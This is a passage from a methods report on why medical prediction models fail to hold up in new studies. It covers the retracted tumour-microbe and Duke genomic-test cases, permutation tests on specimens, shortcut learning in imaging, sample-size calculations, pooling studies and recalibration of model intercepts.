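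Investors put at most $17.5 million into this result, and it isn't known how much of that paid for work on the faulty models. Knight also pointed to a 2022 paper in which his group removed more of the human DNA and still found differences between cancers. Some scientists outside the dispute told The New York Times that microbes do live in tumours and that part of the claim might still be correct.

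The error also wasted other researchers' time. Gihawi and colleagues list more than a dozen studies that used the faulty data, including one that predicted breast cancer survival partly from a microbe that lives in deep-sea vents. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew a 2022 paper on predicting cancer prognosis and drug response because they could not reproduce their results with an updated analysis. These papers would have looked like independent support for the original finding to a reader who didn't check where the data came from.

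### Gene tests that reached patients

Researchers at Duke University developed tests that used gene activity in a tumour to predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, held an inquiry, and its report, *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), says that the tests entered clinical trials "at a very early stage". The National Academies' terms of reference for the inquiry list the registry numbers of the three trials, all in cancer.

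Outside researchers questioned the tests from the outset, according to Applied Clinical Trials, but the trials went ahead. Duke later halted them to check the methods. According to Fierce Biotech's *Duke/Potti data probe taking positive turn*, Duke's outside reviewers approved the work without knowing that researchers at MD Anderson Cancer Center had already reported problems. The trials then restarted. In July 2010, more than 30 scientists asked the National Cancer Institute to suspend the trials until the tests had a proper review.

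The risk to patients in these trials is harder to express in dollars. Statisticians had warned that the tests might harm them, because doctors were using the tests to choose treatment. Technology Networks' *IOM Report Advises Caution When Transferring Omics Research to the Clinic* attributes the episode partly to many parties failing to detect problems or act on them.

### Error, misconduct and luck

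The first two cases look like errors. The retraction notice for the brain-scan study describes a flawed method, and Gihawi and colleagues trace the cancer scores to a contaminated database and a faulty adjustment. In both cases, the original researchers had shared enough data and code for others to find the mistake.

Duke is the only one of the three that involves an allegation of fraud. The Scientist's *More Oversight for Omics Tests* describes the statistical models behind the tests as "faulty and fraudulent". The Institute of Medicine's account of the early criticism mentions major problems in data presentation and statistical analysis, which could have been honest mistakes or deliberate. Patients would have faced the same risk either way, but the difference matters for prevention because a checklist does more to help a careless team than to stop a dishonest one.

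None of the three cases is a clear example of bad luck, probably because failures caused by luck are rarely recorded. Suppose a team runs a sound study of a worthless model on 34 people, half of them ill. The model has about one chance in 35 of classifying at least 23 of them correctly, an accuracy of 68%. If a funder then pays for a large study that finds nothing, critics have no flaw to find and the journal has nothing to retract. Documented cases therefore tend to leave out the money spent following up lucky results.

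The three cases also over-represent famous papers. The 91% figure attracted critics because it was so much higher than brain researchers thought plausible, and Verstynen believes there are "probably a lot of studies" from the same period with similar problems. Wadduwage and colleagues are right that a misleading score can attract millions of dollars, but three cases can't show how often this happens or how much has been spent in total.

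### What a check before funding changes

An invented example shows how much money can be wasted. Suppose researchers develop 100 models, of which 10 contain a real signal and 90 do not. Funders pay for a follow-up study of every model with a good published score. Nine of the 10 models with a signal have a good score, and so do 45 of the 90 without one, because of leakage, tuning or luck. Funders therefore pay for 54 follow-up studies, and 45 of them, or five in six, test models with no real signal.

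This is the positive predictive value again, with models in place of patients. If $b$ is the share of models with a real signal, $s$ the share of real models that pass and $f$ the share of empty models that pass, then

$$\text{share of follow-ups wasted} = \frac{(1-b)f}{(1-b)f + bs}$$

Nobody knows the true values of $b$ and $f$, so this table shows how the answer changes with them. Every entry uses a 90% pass rate for the real models.

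| Empty models that pass | 5 real models in 100 | 10 real models in 100 | 30 real models in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% wasted | 83% wasted | 56% wasted |
| 10% | 68% wasted | 50% wasted | 21% wasted |

Better methods within a single study would reduce $f$, but if 10 of every 100 models are real, even a score that rejects nine out of ten empty models would leave about half of the follow-ups wasted on empty ones.

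Suppose funders first test each of the 54 models on 200 patients from another study, half of whom have the outcome, and fund only the models that classify at least 56% of these patients correctly. A model with no predictive ability has about a 5% chance of passing, while a model that is 60% accurate on outside patients has an 89% chance. Assume each check costs $100,000 and each follow-up study costs $4 million, roughly the size of the grant for the brain-scan test.

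| | Fund on the published score | Check on 200 outside patients first |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups of real models | 9 | 8 |
| Follow-ups of empty models | 45 | 2 |
| Cost of checks | $0 | $5.4 million |
| Cost of follow-ups | $216 million | $40 million |
| Cost per real model followed up | $24 million | $5.7 million |

The check loses one real model and saves about $171 million. Its exact cost matters little, because it would save money at any price below about $3.3 million per model. It is harder to find suitable outside data that does not share the original flaw. The cancer models could all have passed a check on another table of counts taken from the same faulty source.

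The brain-scan grant of $3.8 million for 500 planned participants works out to $7,600 each, including a second scan and nine months of follow-up. At that rate, testing the model on 20 new people, 10 from each group, would have cost $152,000, or 4% of the grant. Twenty people would have been enough for a useful test because the claimed accuracy of 91% is so far above chance. A model that was truly 91% accurate would get at least 15 of the 20 right more than 99% of the time, while one that guessed at random would do so only 2% of the time.

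Re-analysis can be even cheaper. The replication attempt that raised doubts about the brain-scan model took about a month and used files the team had already posted.

### The cost of stopping too early

Weak signals are much harder to test, and a check on too few patients will reject many of them. The table below gives the chance that a model with a real signal passes a check on outside patients, half of whom have the outcome. In every row, the pass mark is set so that 5% of models with no signal pass.

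| Outside patients | True accuracy 55% | True accuracy 60% | True accuracy 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 41% | 90% |
| 200 | 41% | 89% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

If the real models in the invented example were only 55% accurate, the check on 200 patients would pass about four of the nine and discard the other five. A check on 1,000 patients would pass about eight. At $500 per patient, the larger checks and the extra follow-ups would add about $38 million, or roughly $9.4 million for each additional real model. Whether that is worth paying depends on how useful a model with 55% accuracy would be. Such a model is usually of little use on its own, but it can help researchers see which measurements are worth improving or combining with others.

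In Psychiatric News, Chekroud compares small prediction studies with phase 1 drug trials, a comparison that allows for both mistakes. Phase 1 trials test a new drug on a small number of people, and many drugs that look promising at that stage fail in phase 2 or 3. Companies expect this, so they don't run a phase 3 trial based on a phase 1 result alone or give up on a disease because one drug failed. Chekroud says the prediction models are "getting incrementally better".

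The comparison suits results that were off by chance better than results produced by error. A small study without such errors gives a noisy but unbiased estimate, which a larger study can refine. The 91% and the near-perfect cancer scores came from errors, so repeating the same analysis on more of the same data would have produced more high scores.

Smucny and colleagues' random forest model of psychosis risk fell from 90% accuracy to 77% in a second cohort, but in *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* they write that the field should "eschew nihilism". All their algorithms ranked people better than chance in the second cohort, even though they had only 62 people who developed psychosis to learn from. Smucny and colleagues accept that the models are not ready for clinics, where they say doctors generally need positive and negative predictive values of 80%. They build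 such models and hope to continue, but their data support the warning against nihilism. Logistic regression did almost as well in the second cohort as in the first, so the same eight predictors carried a modest signal despite the random forest's drop in accuracy.

The antipsychotic models are a similar case. They averaged 0.54 in other trials. A funder who took that as proof that remission is unpredictable would have stopped funding the work before later teams, using other predictors and more patients, reached 0.64 to 0.68. Those scores are still too low for clinical use, so the funder would have lost only a research lead.

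A failed check is a good reason to stop only if it included enough patients to rule out a useful result. Suppose a model with a balanced accuracy of 0.60 would be useful to doctors, and a check gives 0.54. With 200 patients, half of whom have the outcome, the margin of error is 0.07, so the true figure could be 0.60. With 2,000 patients, the margin is 0.02, so the funder can stop with little risk of abandoning a useful model.

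## Can the failure be foreseen with data from one study?

Testing a model on outside patients requires a second dataset, and most teams report results from only one. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, counted 4,354 papers on clinical prediction models from 2025, of which only 604 (14%) mentioned a test on outside patients in the title or abstract. A team with a single study can still learn more about its model than it would from a random split of its data.

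### Holding out patients, sites or periods

A random split makes the test patients as similar as possible to the training patients. Researchers can instead hold out a group that differs from the rest in a known way and compare the model's score on that group with its score from a random split. If the two scores differ greatly, the model depended on something that the held-out group does not share with the training patients.

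| Held-out group | What a lower score suggests | What the training and test data still share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole patients | The model was recognising individual people | Sites, staff, protocol, years |
| Whole sites | The model depended on one site's equipment, staff or kind of patient | Protocol, years |
| The latest patients | The model depended on treatments or habits that have since changed | Sites, protocol |

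*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) compared two kinds of cross-validation on heart recordings. Splitting the recordings at random overestimated accuracy at new sources, even when the training data came from several sources. Leaving out one whole source at a time gave estimates with almost no bias, but they varied more.

Alpers and Westphal split data from the International Stroke Trial into training and test sets in several ways. The trial enrolled 19,435 patients at 467 hospitals in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996. Using the five countries with the most patients, they fitted random forests to predict death within 14 days from 21 facts recorded at the start. They tested the models on a random fifth of the patients, on the following year's patients, on a country missing from the training data, or on a new country in the following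 year. They also scored each model on held-back patients from the same countries and years as its training data.

With the random split, the two scores were about equal, as expected. Testing on the next year's data also made almost no difference on average, while testing in a new country lowered the AUC by up to a few hundredths. In a more careful analysis of the new-country test, the average loss was 0.012, with a confidence interval from a loss of 0.051 to a gain of 0.028.

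The average loss hides large differences between countries, and about 73% of the variation reflected real differences rather than chance. For a model trained on 5,000 patients, Alpers and Westphal expect an AUC of 0.78 on familiar patients (plausible range 0.73 to 0.83) and 0.77 in a new country (0.67 to 0.88). The range for a new country is about twice as wide, and the trial data can't show where in it the next country would fall.

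The trial also used one protocol in all five countries and assigned treatments at random. In ordinary care, doctors choose the treatment, perhaps after seeing the model's prediction. No way of dividing the trial's patients can reproduce that change.

The method also works less well when sites are small. The five schizophrenia trials enrolled about ten patients per site, and three or four of them would have reached remission, so a score for one held-out site would be almost meaningless. Researchers would have to hold out whole countries or regions instead.

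Data from one study are sometimes enough to judge a model. Collins and colleagues argue that immediate external validation may be unnecessary if the dataset is large and represents the patients the model is meant for, and if the internal testing was sound. They criticise journals that refuse to publish a model without external validation, because this rule can push researchers into misleading tests on small or unrepresentative groups. The schizophrenia trials do not meet Collins and colleagues' conditions, because they were small and at least one excluded patients with a history of treatment resistance, whom any clinic would see.

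### Shuffling the labels of whole specimens

Laboratory datasets often contain thousands of images from a handful of specimens. Holding out whole specimens then leaves only two or three for the test. Wadduwage and colleagues propose a different check, which measures how well a model would score if the labels meant nothing. Suppose a laboratory has images of ten bacterial strains, five resistant to an antibiotic and five not. The check goes like this:

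1. Fit a model to the true labels and record its accuracy on held-back images.
2. Shuffle the ten labels among the ten strains, so that five strains still count as resistant. Every image takes the new label of its strain.
3. Fit a new model to the shuffled labels and record its accuracy on held-back images, judged by the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every possible labelling, or for a large random sample.
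5. Compute the p-value, which is the share of all labellings, including the true one, that score at least as well as the true labels.

$$p = \frac{\text{number of labellings with accuracy} \geq \text{accuracy on the true labels}}{\text{number of labellings}}$$

If the model works by recognising strains, it can memorise any set of labels, so it scores about as well on shuffled labels as on the true ones and the p-value is high. If the resistant strains have something in common, the true labels are easier to predict than most shuffled ones and the p-value is low.

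The team first tried this on a public collection of handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits represented a specimen, with 0 to 4 in one group and 5 to 9 in the other. They then rotated the first group's images by a chosen angle to create a real difference between the groups.

| Rotation of the first group | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 0.908 |
| 5° | 98.9% | 0.728 |
| 10° | 99.7% | 0.008 |
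| 45° | 99.9% | 0.008 |

Without rotation, the groups had nothing in common except the label, yet the network was 98.5% accurate because it recognised the digits. About 91% of the labellings did at least as well, which is a p-value of about 0.91. Rotating by 10° raised accuracy by only 1.2 points but lowered the p-value to 0.008.

A second type of network, a small vision transformer, gave erratic results. At 45° its p-value was 0.336, although the difference between the groups was large. Wadduwage and colleagues think this network was too powerful for the task, and a much smaller version gave p-values that fell steadily as the rotation increased. Unstable training may also explain the results, since the first transformer's accuracy at 10° had a standard deviation of almost ten points over five repeats. Either way, the p-value depends on the choice of model, so a team that tries several models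 and reports the lowest p-value is again reporting its best attempt.

The team then tested real bacteria, using microscope images for three tasks and Raman spectra (patterns of scattered laser light) for two.

| Task | Specimens in each group | Accuracy | p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant or susceptible | 5 and 5 | 72% | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| Gram-positive or Gram-negative | 3 and 7 | 76% | 0.34 | 0.008 |
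| *Acinetobacter baumannii* or *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 4 and 5 | 77% | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| Treated with penicillin or meropenem (three models) | 7 and 8 | 75–80% | 0.001–0.105 | 0.0002 |
| MRSA or ordinary *Staphylococcus aureus* (three models) | 2 and 3 | 70–80% | 0.8–1.0 | 0.1 |

The accuracies in the first three rows are within five points of each other, but the p-values lead to different conclusions. For resistance, nearly a third of the labellings did as well as the true one. A network trained from scratch on the same task had a higher accuracy, 80%, but also a higher p-value, 0.61. For the two species, only about six of the 126 labellings did as well as the true one. That is weak evidence, because with three such tasks there is a 14% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck.

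A high p-value, as in the Gram result, does not prove that there is nothing to find. Gram-positive and Gram-negative bacteria have different cell walls, but the model may have missed the difference, or ten strains may have been too few. The 76% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because always answering "negative" would be right about 70% of the time if each strain supplied a similar number of images.

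### Too few specimens for a small p-value

The number of possible labellings depends only on how many specimens are in each group. With $B$ specimens, $k$ of them in the first group, it is

$$M = \frac{B!}{k!\,(B-k)!}$$

The count of labellings that do as well as the true one includes the true one itself, so the p-value can't be lower than $1/M$. With five specimens in each group, there are 252 possible labellings and the p-value can be as low as 0.004. With two in one group and three in the other, there are only 10, so the MRSA test could not have reached 0.05 even with a perfect model. Wadduwage and colleagues took the high p-values across models as evidence that the spectra carry no sign of resistance. The p-values do show that the 70% to 80% accuracies are not evidence of such a sign, since almost every other labelling did at least as well as the true one. But five specimens are too few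 to show that the spectra carry no sign of resistance.

With equal groups, a team also can't count on a p-value below $2/M$. Swapping the labels, so that every resistant strain becomes susceptible and every susceptible strain becomes resistant, leaves the task the same. A model should therefore score about the same with either labelling, and either may come out slightly ahead by chance. The digit results fit this. At the eight rotations of 10° or more, the first network's p-value was 0.008 six times and 0.004 twice.

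| Specimens in each group | Labellings | Smallest p-value | Smallest p-value a team can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 3 and 4 | 35 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

A test that shuffles labels between specimens needs at least seven of them to produce a p-value below 0.05, and many more to detect a moderate signal. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated studies in which each person supplied between 8 and 30 stretches of sensor data. Shuffling labels between people detected a moderate effect in 25% of studies with 20 people, 52% with 40 and 93% with 80. When there was no effect, this test gave a false alarm in 2.5% to 10% of studies, compared with 70% to 80% for a standard test that counted every stretch of data as independent.

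Alve also shows that when researchers test a model by shuffling the labels, they must repeat every step that uses the labels, including the choice of model, for each shuffle. In simulations with no real effect, the best of eight candidate models was selected and then tested. Shuffling the labels for only the selected model gave a false alarm 24% of the time. Repeating the selection among all eight models for each shuffle gave a false alarm 4% of the time.

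This version of the test could have helped with the schizophrenia models. Repeating the choice among 400 settings for every shuffle would show how high a tuned score gets by luck alone, and so how much of the 0.60 in cross-validation came from the tuning. Shuffling labels between patients can't uncover any confusion between images and specimens here, because each patient had one set of measurements. With 40,000 models per trial, 1,000 shuffles would mean fitting 40 million models for each trial, which is a lot of computing, although each model is small.

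### When the label goes with something else

Suppose the laboratory photographed all five resistant strains on Monday and all five susceptible ones on Tuesday, and Monday's images were slightly brighter. A model could then separate the groups by brightness alone. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between brightness and label, so accuracy falls and the p-value is close to its minimum. The model passes the permutation test but does no better than chance in a laboratory where brightness is unrelated to resistance. Holding out whole strains would not reveal the problem either, because every held-out resistant strain was also photographed on Monday.

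A low p-value means that something in the images is associated with the label across the study's specimens, but not that the association will hold in the next study. Wadduwage and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a small p-value "reflects a generalizable signal". In their own digit check, the rotation they added has nothing to do with which digit an image shows, and a tilted camera would have produced the same difference. The test's logic comes from experiments in which researchers assign treatments at random, so a treatment is associated with the day of the week only by chance. Antibiotic resistance isn't assigned at random, so it can be associated with the day of the week for other reasons.

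Researchers can sometimes check whether another factor explains a model's accuracy if they recorded that factor and it varies within both groups. Alve analysed wrist-sensor recordings from 55 people, 23 of them with depression, and got an AUC of 0.928 with a p-value of 0.005. Five of the people with depression were in hospital, where ward routine could have changed how they moved. Without those five, the AUC was 0.927 and the p-value 0.009. People with depression had also worn the sensor for fewer days, 17 on average against 23, and matching the groups on days worn gave an AUC of 0.890. These checks rule out hospital stays and days worn as explanations, but not factors that nobody recorded.

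For known groupings such as sites, Alve advises shuffling labels only within each group. If four of Monday's five strains and one of Tuesday's five were resistant, shuffling within days would allow 5 × 5 = 25 labellings, all with four resistant strains on Monday. A model that relied only on brightness would do about as well on most of them, so the p-value would be high. But if all of Monday's strains and none of Tuesday's were resistant, only one labelling would be possible and the p-value would always be 1. Nothing in the data could then distinguish the effect of resistance from that of the day.

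The covid-19 X-ray detectors came close to this extreme. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee warn in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that even a test at another hospital may not be enough, since the same shortcut can exist there.

### Estimating accuracy elsewhere without the patients

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, try to put a number on a model's reliance on shortcuts. They trained networks on X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings, lung sounds and discharge summaries. They then trained the same kind of network on scrambled copies of the same data, with the pixels of each image, the time points of each recording, or the words and letters of each text in random order. Scrambling an X-ray destroys the anatomy and leaves only the overall mix of light and dark. If a network can still predict the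 disease, it is probably using something like a scanner's contrast setting. The team assumes that this part of the accuracy will vanish at another hospital and subtracts it:

$$\text{AUC elsewhere} \approx \text{AUC at home} - (\text{AUC on scrambled data} - 0.5)$$

They checked the estimate on 11 pairs of datasets, six of which are in this table.

| Training data | Test data | AUC at home | AUC on scrambled data | Estimated AUC elsewhere | Actual AUC elsewhere |
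|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford | Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Covid-19 X-rays, public collection | Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT scans, Toronto | Another Toronto department | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart recordings, Germany | Russia | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Discharge summaries, Boston | Toronto | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

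The team reports an average error of four points, but overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in that figure. The average absolute error across the 11 pairs was about 0.05 for the estimate and 0.17 for the AUC from the original study. The original AUC was closer for two pairs and equally far off for a third. Guessing 0.70 for every pair would have matched most of the improvement, with an average absolute error of 0.06, though nobody could have known beforehand that 0.70 was the right number.

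The formula's largest error, 0.18, was on the heart recordings. Scrambling preserves the range of voltages, which thickened heart muscle can raise, so the scrambled data probably still contained real signs of disease. The network trained on scrambled recordings scored 0.60 on scrambled recordings from the other hospital, which suggests that some of what the formula subtracted did carry over. The method can also err in the other direction, because it misses shortcuts that depend on the arrangement of an image rather than its brightness and doesn't account for changes in the kind of patient. It doesn't apply to the schizophrenia models, because a list of age, symptom ratings and blood tests has no order to scramble.

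*Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) estimates a model's AUC in a second study from the summary table that most clinical papers publish, without using that study's patient records. The method gives each patient in the original data a weight so that the weighted averages match the second study's table, both for patients with the outcome and for those without it. Many sets of weights would do this, so the method uses the set closest to equal weights. The AUC in the weighted data is the estimate for the second study.

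In simulated studies of 5,000 patients, a model's AUC fell from about 0.85 in the original setting to 0.73 in a new one, partly because one predictor had a much weaker effect there. The estimate of the AUC in the new setting was off by 0.011 on average when the predictors were related to each other in the same way in both settings. The error was 0.043 when those relationships differed strongly, because published tables rarely report them.

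*Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023) repeated the test on five US health databases. The models predicted five outcomes, such as fractures and seizures, in people taking medication for depression. For most models that used 84 facts from the medical history plus age and sex, the estimated AUC was closer to the actual AUC in the other database than the AUC in the database where the model was developed. For models that used only age and sex, the estimate was sometimes further away, since weights based only on age and sex can't correct for other differences between the databases.

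Weighting also can't make up for groups of patients who are missing from the data. In one of the databases 97% of people were 65 or older, and in another fewer than 1% were. The software checks for such gaps and gives no estimate when it finds one. El-Hay and colleagues recommend the method for discarding poor models early, but expect real external validation to still be necessary. The method would be hard to use on the schizophrenia trials, because it works best with many more patients than predictors and can't make data from teenagers represent 70-year-olds.

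### What one study can and cannot expose

| Cause of failure | Can one study expose it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises patients or specimens | Yes | Hold out whole patients, or shuffle labels between specimens |
| Tuning made the score too high | Yes | Nested cross-validation, or repeating the tuning for each shuffle |
| The model depends on a site | Yes, with several sites that each have both outcomes | Hold out whole sites |
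| Practice changes over time | Only changes that happened during the study | Hold out the latest patients |
| The next study has a different mix of patients | Partly, if the first study includes some patients of each kind | Weight patients to match a published table |
| Something irrelevant always goes with the outcome | Usually not, though scrambling can give a warning for images and recordings | Scramble the data and retrain |
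| All patients share a protocol, entry rule or treatment policy | No | Compare with a study that lacks it |

A team with only one of the schizophrenia trials could have foreseen most of the failure. The model's cross-validated score would already have been too low for clinical use, and the model would have done about as badly on a held-back half of that trial as it did on other trials. But the team could not have measured how much of the remaining accuracy depended on the trial's entry rules, drugs and four-week schedule.

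## What makes a model more likely to hold up in the next study?

Researchers can recruit more patients or choose fewer predictors before fitting a model, change how they fit it, or adjust it afterwards to a new hospital. The evidence is strongest for remedies against overfitting, because researchers can measure overfitting directly in simulations. It is weaker for remedies against differences between studies, because researchers have to assume those differences when they design a simulation.

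### Enough patients for the number of predictors

The traditional rule asks for ten patients with the outcome per predictor. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, replace it with four calculations, because the right number also depends on the base rate and on how well the predictors work. For a yes-or-no outcome, each calculation gives the number of patients that meets one aim, and the study needs the largest of the four:

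1. Estimate the base rate to within five percentage points.
2. Keep the average error in the predicted probabilities small, for example five percentage points.
3. Keep overfitting so low that shrinking the weights by 10% would correct it.
4. Keep the model's apparent fit close to its fit on new patients.

Limiting overfitting usually takes the most patients. The calculation starts from an estimate of how far an overfitted model's weights need to shrink:

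$$S = 1 - \frac{p}{LR}$$

Here $p$ is the number of predictors, and $LR$ is twice the gain in log-likelihood over a model that gives every patient the base rate. A useless predictor raises $LR$ by about 1 on average by chance, so $p/LR$ is roughly the share of the apparent fit expected from chance. Multiplying the weights by $S$ should correct for this overfitting. With 20 predictors and an $LR$ of 200, $S$ is 0.9.

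To get a number of patients $n$, Riley and colleagues express the fit as $R^2 = 1 - e^{-LR/n}$, which is 0 for a worthless model. Rearranging gives

$$n = \frac{p}{(S-1)\,\ln(1 - R^2/S)}$$

where $R^2$ is the value the team expects on new patients and $R^2/S$ is the inflated value on the training data.

Chekroud and colleagues had 217 predictors and a remission rate of 34%. At that rate $R^2$ cannot exceed 0.72. Riley and colleagues assume 15% of the maximum in one of their examples as a cautious guess, which here gives 0.108. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.70, a generous figure for these models. With $S = 0.9$,

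$$n = \frac{217}{(-0.1) \times \ln(0.88)} = \frac{217}{0.01278} \approx 17{,}000$$

The largest training set in the original study had 1,414 patients, enough for 18 predictors. The trial of older adults had enough patients for one predictor. Hieronymus and colleagues used 33 predictors, which would need about 2,600 patients, or 4,800 if the AUC were only 0.65. Their largest training set had 4,384.

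The formula applies to ordinary logistic regression. Riley and colleagues warn that an elastic net can still overfit, because the strength of its penalty also has to be estimated from the data. If a model fits a small dataset very well by luck, the estimated penalty tends to be too weak.

*Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression* (Pate, Martin and Riley, 2026) tested the formula on thousands of simulated scenarios. For models with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.85, the formula gave too few patients, and $S$ averaged 0.84 instead of 0.9. Below 0.70, it gave more than necessary. Simulating the planned study and adding patients until $S$ reached 0.9 worked much better, with an average error of 0.004. But these are averages over many datasets, and a single dataset of the recommended size can still produce a badly overfitted model. *A general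 sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a team choose a sample size that gives, for example, a 90% chance that the ideal multiplier for the weights lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Its simulations work with any algorithm.

Flexible algorithms need more patients. Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, simulated outcomes from the records of two large groups of British heart patients. They set a target for the average error in predicted probabilities and started from the sample size recommended for logistic regression. Boosting, which builds decision trees that correct earlier ones, needed two to three times that many patients to meet the target, even when the simulated outcomes followed a boosting model. Random forests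 missed the target even with 12 times as many. Random forests may still rank patients well, and in the 18 schizophrenia trials one had a higher balanced accuracy than the elastic net.

Many prediction models are developed with too few patients. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, examined 119 logistic regression models from papers published in July 2020. Only nine papers justified their number of patients, and of the 94 models with enough information for the calculation, 69 (73%) had too few. The median AUC was 0.83 for these models and 0.84 for the others, so a reader could not have identified the problem from the scores.

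Enough patients make a score trustworthy for more patients of the same kind. They do nothing about a hospital that measures symptoms differently.

### Choosing fewer predictors in advance

When a team cannot recruit more patients, it can consider fewer predictors. In one of Riley and colleagues' examples, a model of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, needs 5,249 women for 30 predictors and 3,500 for 20. The predictor count includes interaction terms and every candidate the team considers, so dropping predictors after seeing how they relate to the outcome does not reduce the number of patients needed.

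The best direct evidence that using fewer predictors helps is the random-number experiment by Hieronymus and colleagues, though removing real predictors would usually help less. A short list also seems to reduce accuracy little, since the remission models of Coutts and colleagues kept their accuracy with eight or nine variables, though the team used the data to choose them.

As an easy check, Hieronymus and colleagues suggest comparing a model that uses a short list of predictors based on earlier research with one that uses every available predictor. If the short-list model does better on held-back patients, the algorithm is not selecting predictors well. They also expect that adding a patient's early response to treatment would improve predictions. Such a model could not guide the choice of the first drug, but it could help a doctor decide when to switch.

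### Training on several studies

Pooling adds patients, which reduces overfitting, and exposes the model to differences between studies. The schizophrenia trials show the benefit of more patients more clearly than the benefit of more varied studies. Pooling four trials left Chekroud and colleagues' average at 0.54, but the pooled data still had far too few patients for 217 predictors. On the three trials that Hieronymus and colleagues kept aside, balanced accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.68 as the training set grew from 384 to 4,384 patients, all from trials of two related drugs.

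Pooling varied studies helps a model handle only the differences those studies contain. Lasko and colleagues describe a common experience with hospital records in which adding a second hospital's data to the training set restores accuracy at that hospital, but accuracy at a third can still be close to chance.

*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) found 18 papers on methods for fitting models so that they transfer better to new settings. In one, Reps and colleagues fitted a separate penalised regression to each of five health databases and combined the predictions. On a database left out of training, the combined model ranked patients better, but its predicted probabilities were still poorly calibrated. This approach also lets each hospital fit its own model and share only the weights, so patient records need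 not leave the hospital.

Another method, by V. M. T. de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), rewards agreement between studies. It adds or removes predictors one at a time, tests each version on one left-out study after another, and penalises versions whose accuracy varies. An invented example with four trials and two sets of predictors shows the effect:

| AUC in the left-out trial | Set A | Set B |
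|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Trial 2 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Trial 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Trial 4 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Average minus the standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.63 |

Ordinary selection would choose set A for its higher average, but a penalty equal to the standard deviation would favor set B. A hospital like the one in trial 1 would lose 0.09 of AUC in exchange for a model that should perform better at other sites. Lasko and colleagues expect this kind of loss whenever a model gives up patterns that vary between sites.

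The penalty also requires a reliable estimate of the variation. In the schizophrenia data, a single trial's score could be off by as much as 0.11 by chance, so the method would mostly favor predictors whose scores happened to be similar across trials.

Other methods in the review rely on medical knowledge. A team might keep age and family history but leave out a predictor such as a statin prescription, because prescribing depends on each centre's policy. Or it might use only causes of the outcome, though this doesn't suit diagnosis, where the predictors are mostly effects of the disease. All these methods require the team to know which relationships are stable, and a wrong assumption could remove a good predictor or keep a bad one. Ploddi and colleagues call for comparisons of the methods on simulated and real data, so it is too early to say which helps most or by how much.

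### Adjusting a model to a new base rate

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities after it has moved. The simplest version changes only the intercept, $\theta_0$, the constant in the weighted sum. It suits a case like the invented model that was fitted to adults, 82.2% of whom responded, and then tested on teenagers, 25.8% of whom did. If only the base rate differs, the correction is the difference between the log odds of the two rates:

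$$\theta_0^{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \ln\frac{0.258}{0.742} - \ln\frac{0.822}{0.178} = \theta_0 - 2.59$$

Every patient's log odds fall by 2.59, which changes the probabilities as follows.

| Original probability | After recalibration |
|---|---|
| 70% | 15% |
| 82% | 26% |
| 93% | 50% |
| 97% | 71% |

The average predicted probability for the teenagers falls from 78% to 26%, which matches their actual response rate. With a cut-off of 0.5, accuracy rises from 29% to 75%, only one point better than predicting that no teenager will respond. The ranking of patients, and so the AUC, does not change.

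The new intercept needs only enough patients to estimate the new base rate. For a margin of five percentage points, that means

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \times 0.258 \times 0.742 \approx 295$$

The 182 teenagers would give a margin of about six points. Once they are used to adjust the model, they count as training data, so a fair test of the adjusted model needs different patients.

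An overfitted model also needs smaller weights. Researchers can use data from the new patients to estimate a single multiplier for all the weights. If the multiplier is 0.5, a prediction of 88% becomes 73% and one of 12% becomes 27%, before any change to the intercept. Re-estimating each weight separately is almost the same as building a new model, and for 217 predictors it would again take about 17,000 patients.

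Recalibration therefore takes little effort and works well when the probabilities are wrong but the ranking is right, as with one of the models of suicide attempts. It could not have fixed the antipsychotic models, because they ranked patients poorly in other trials.

### Testing on later patients in the same system

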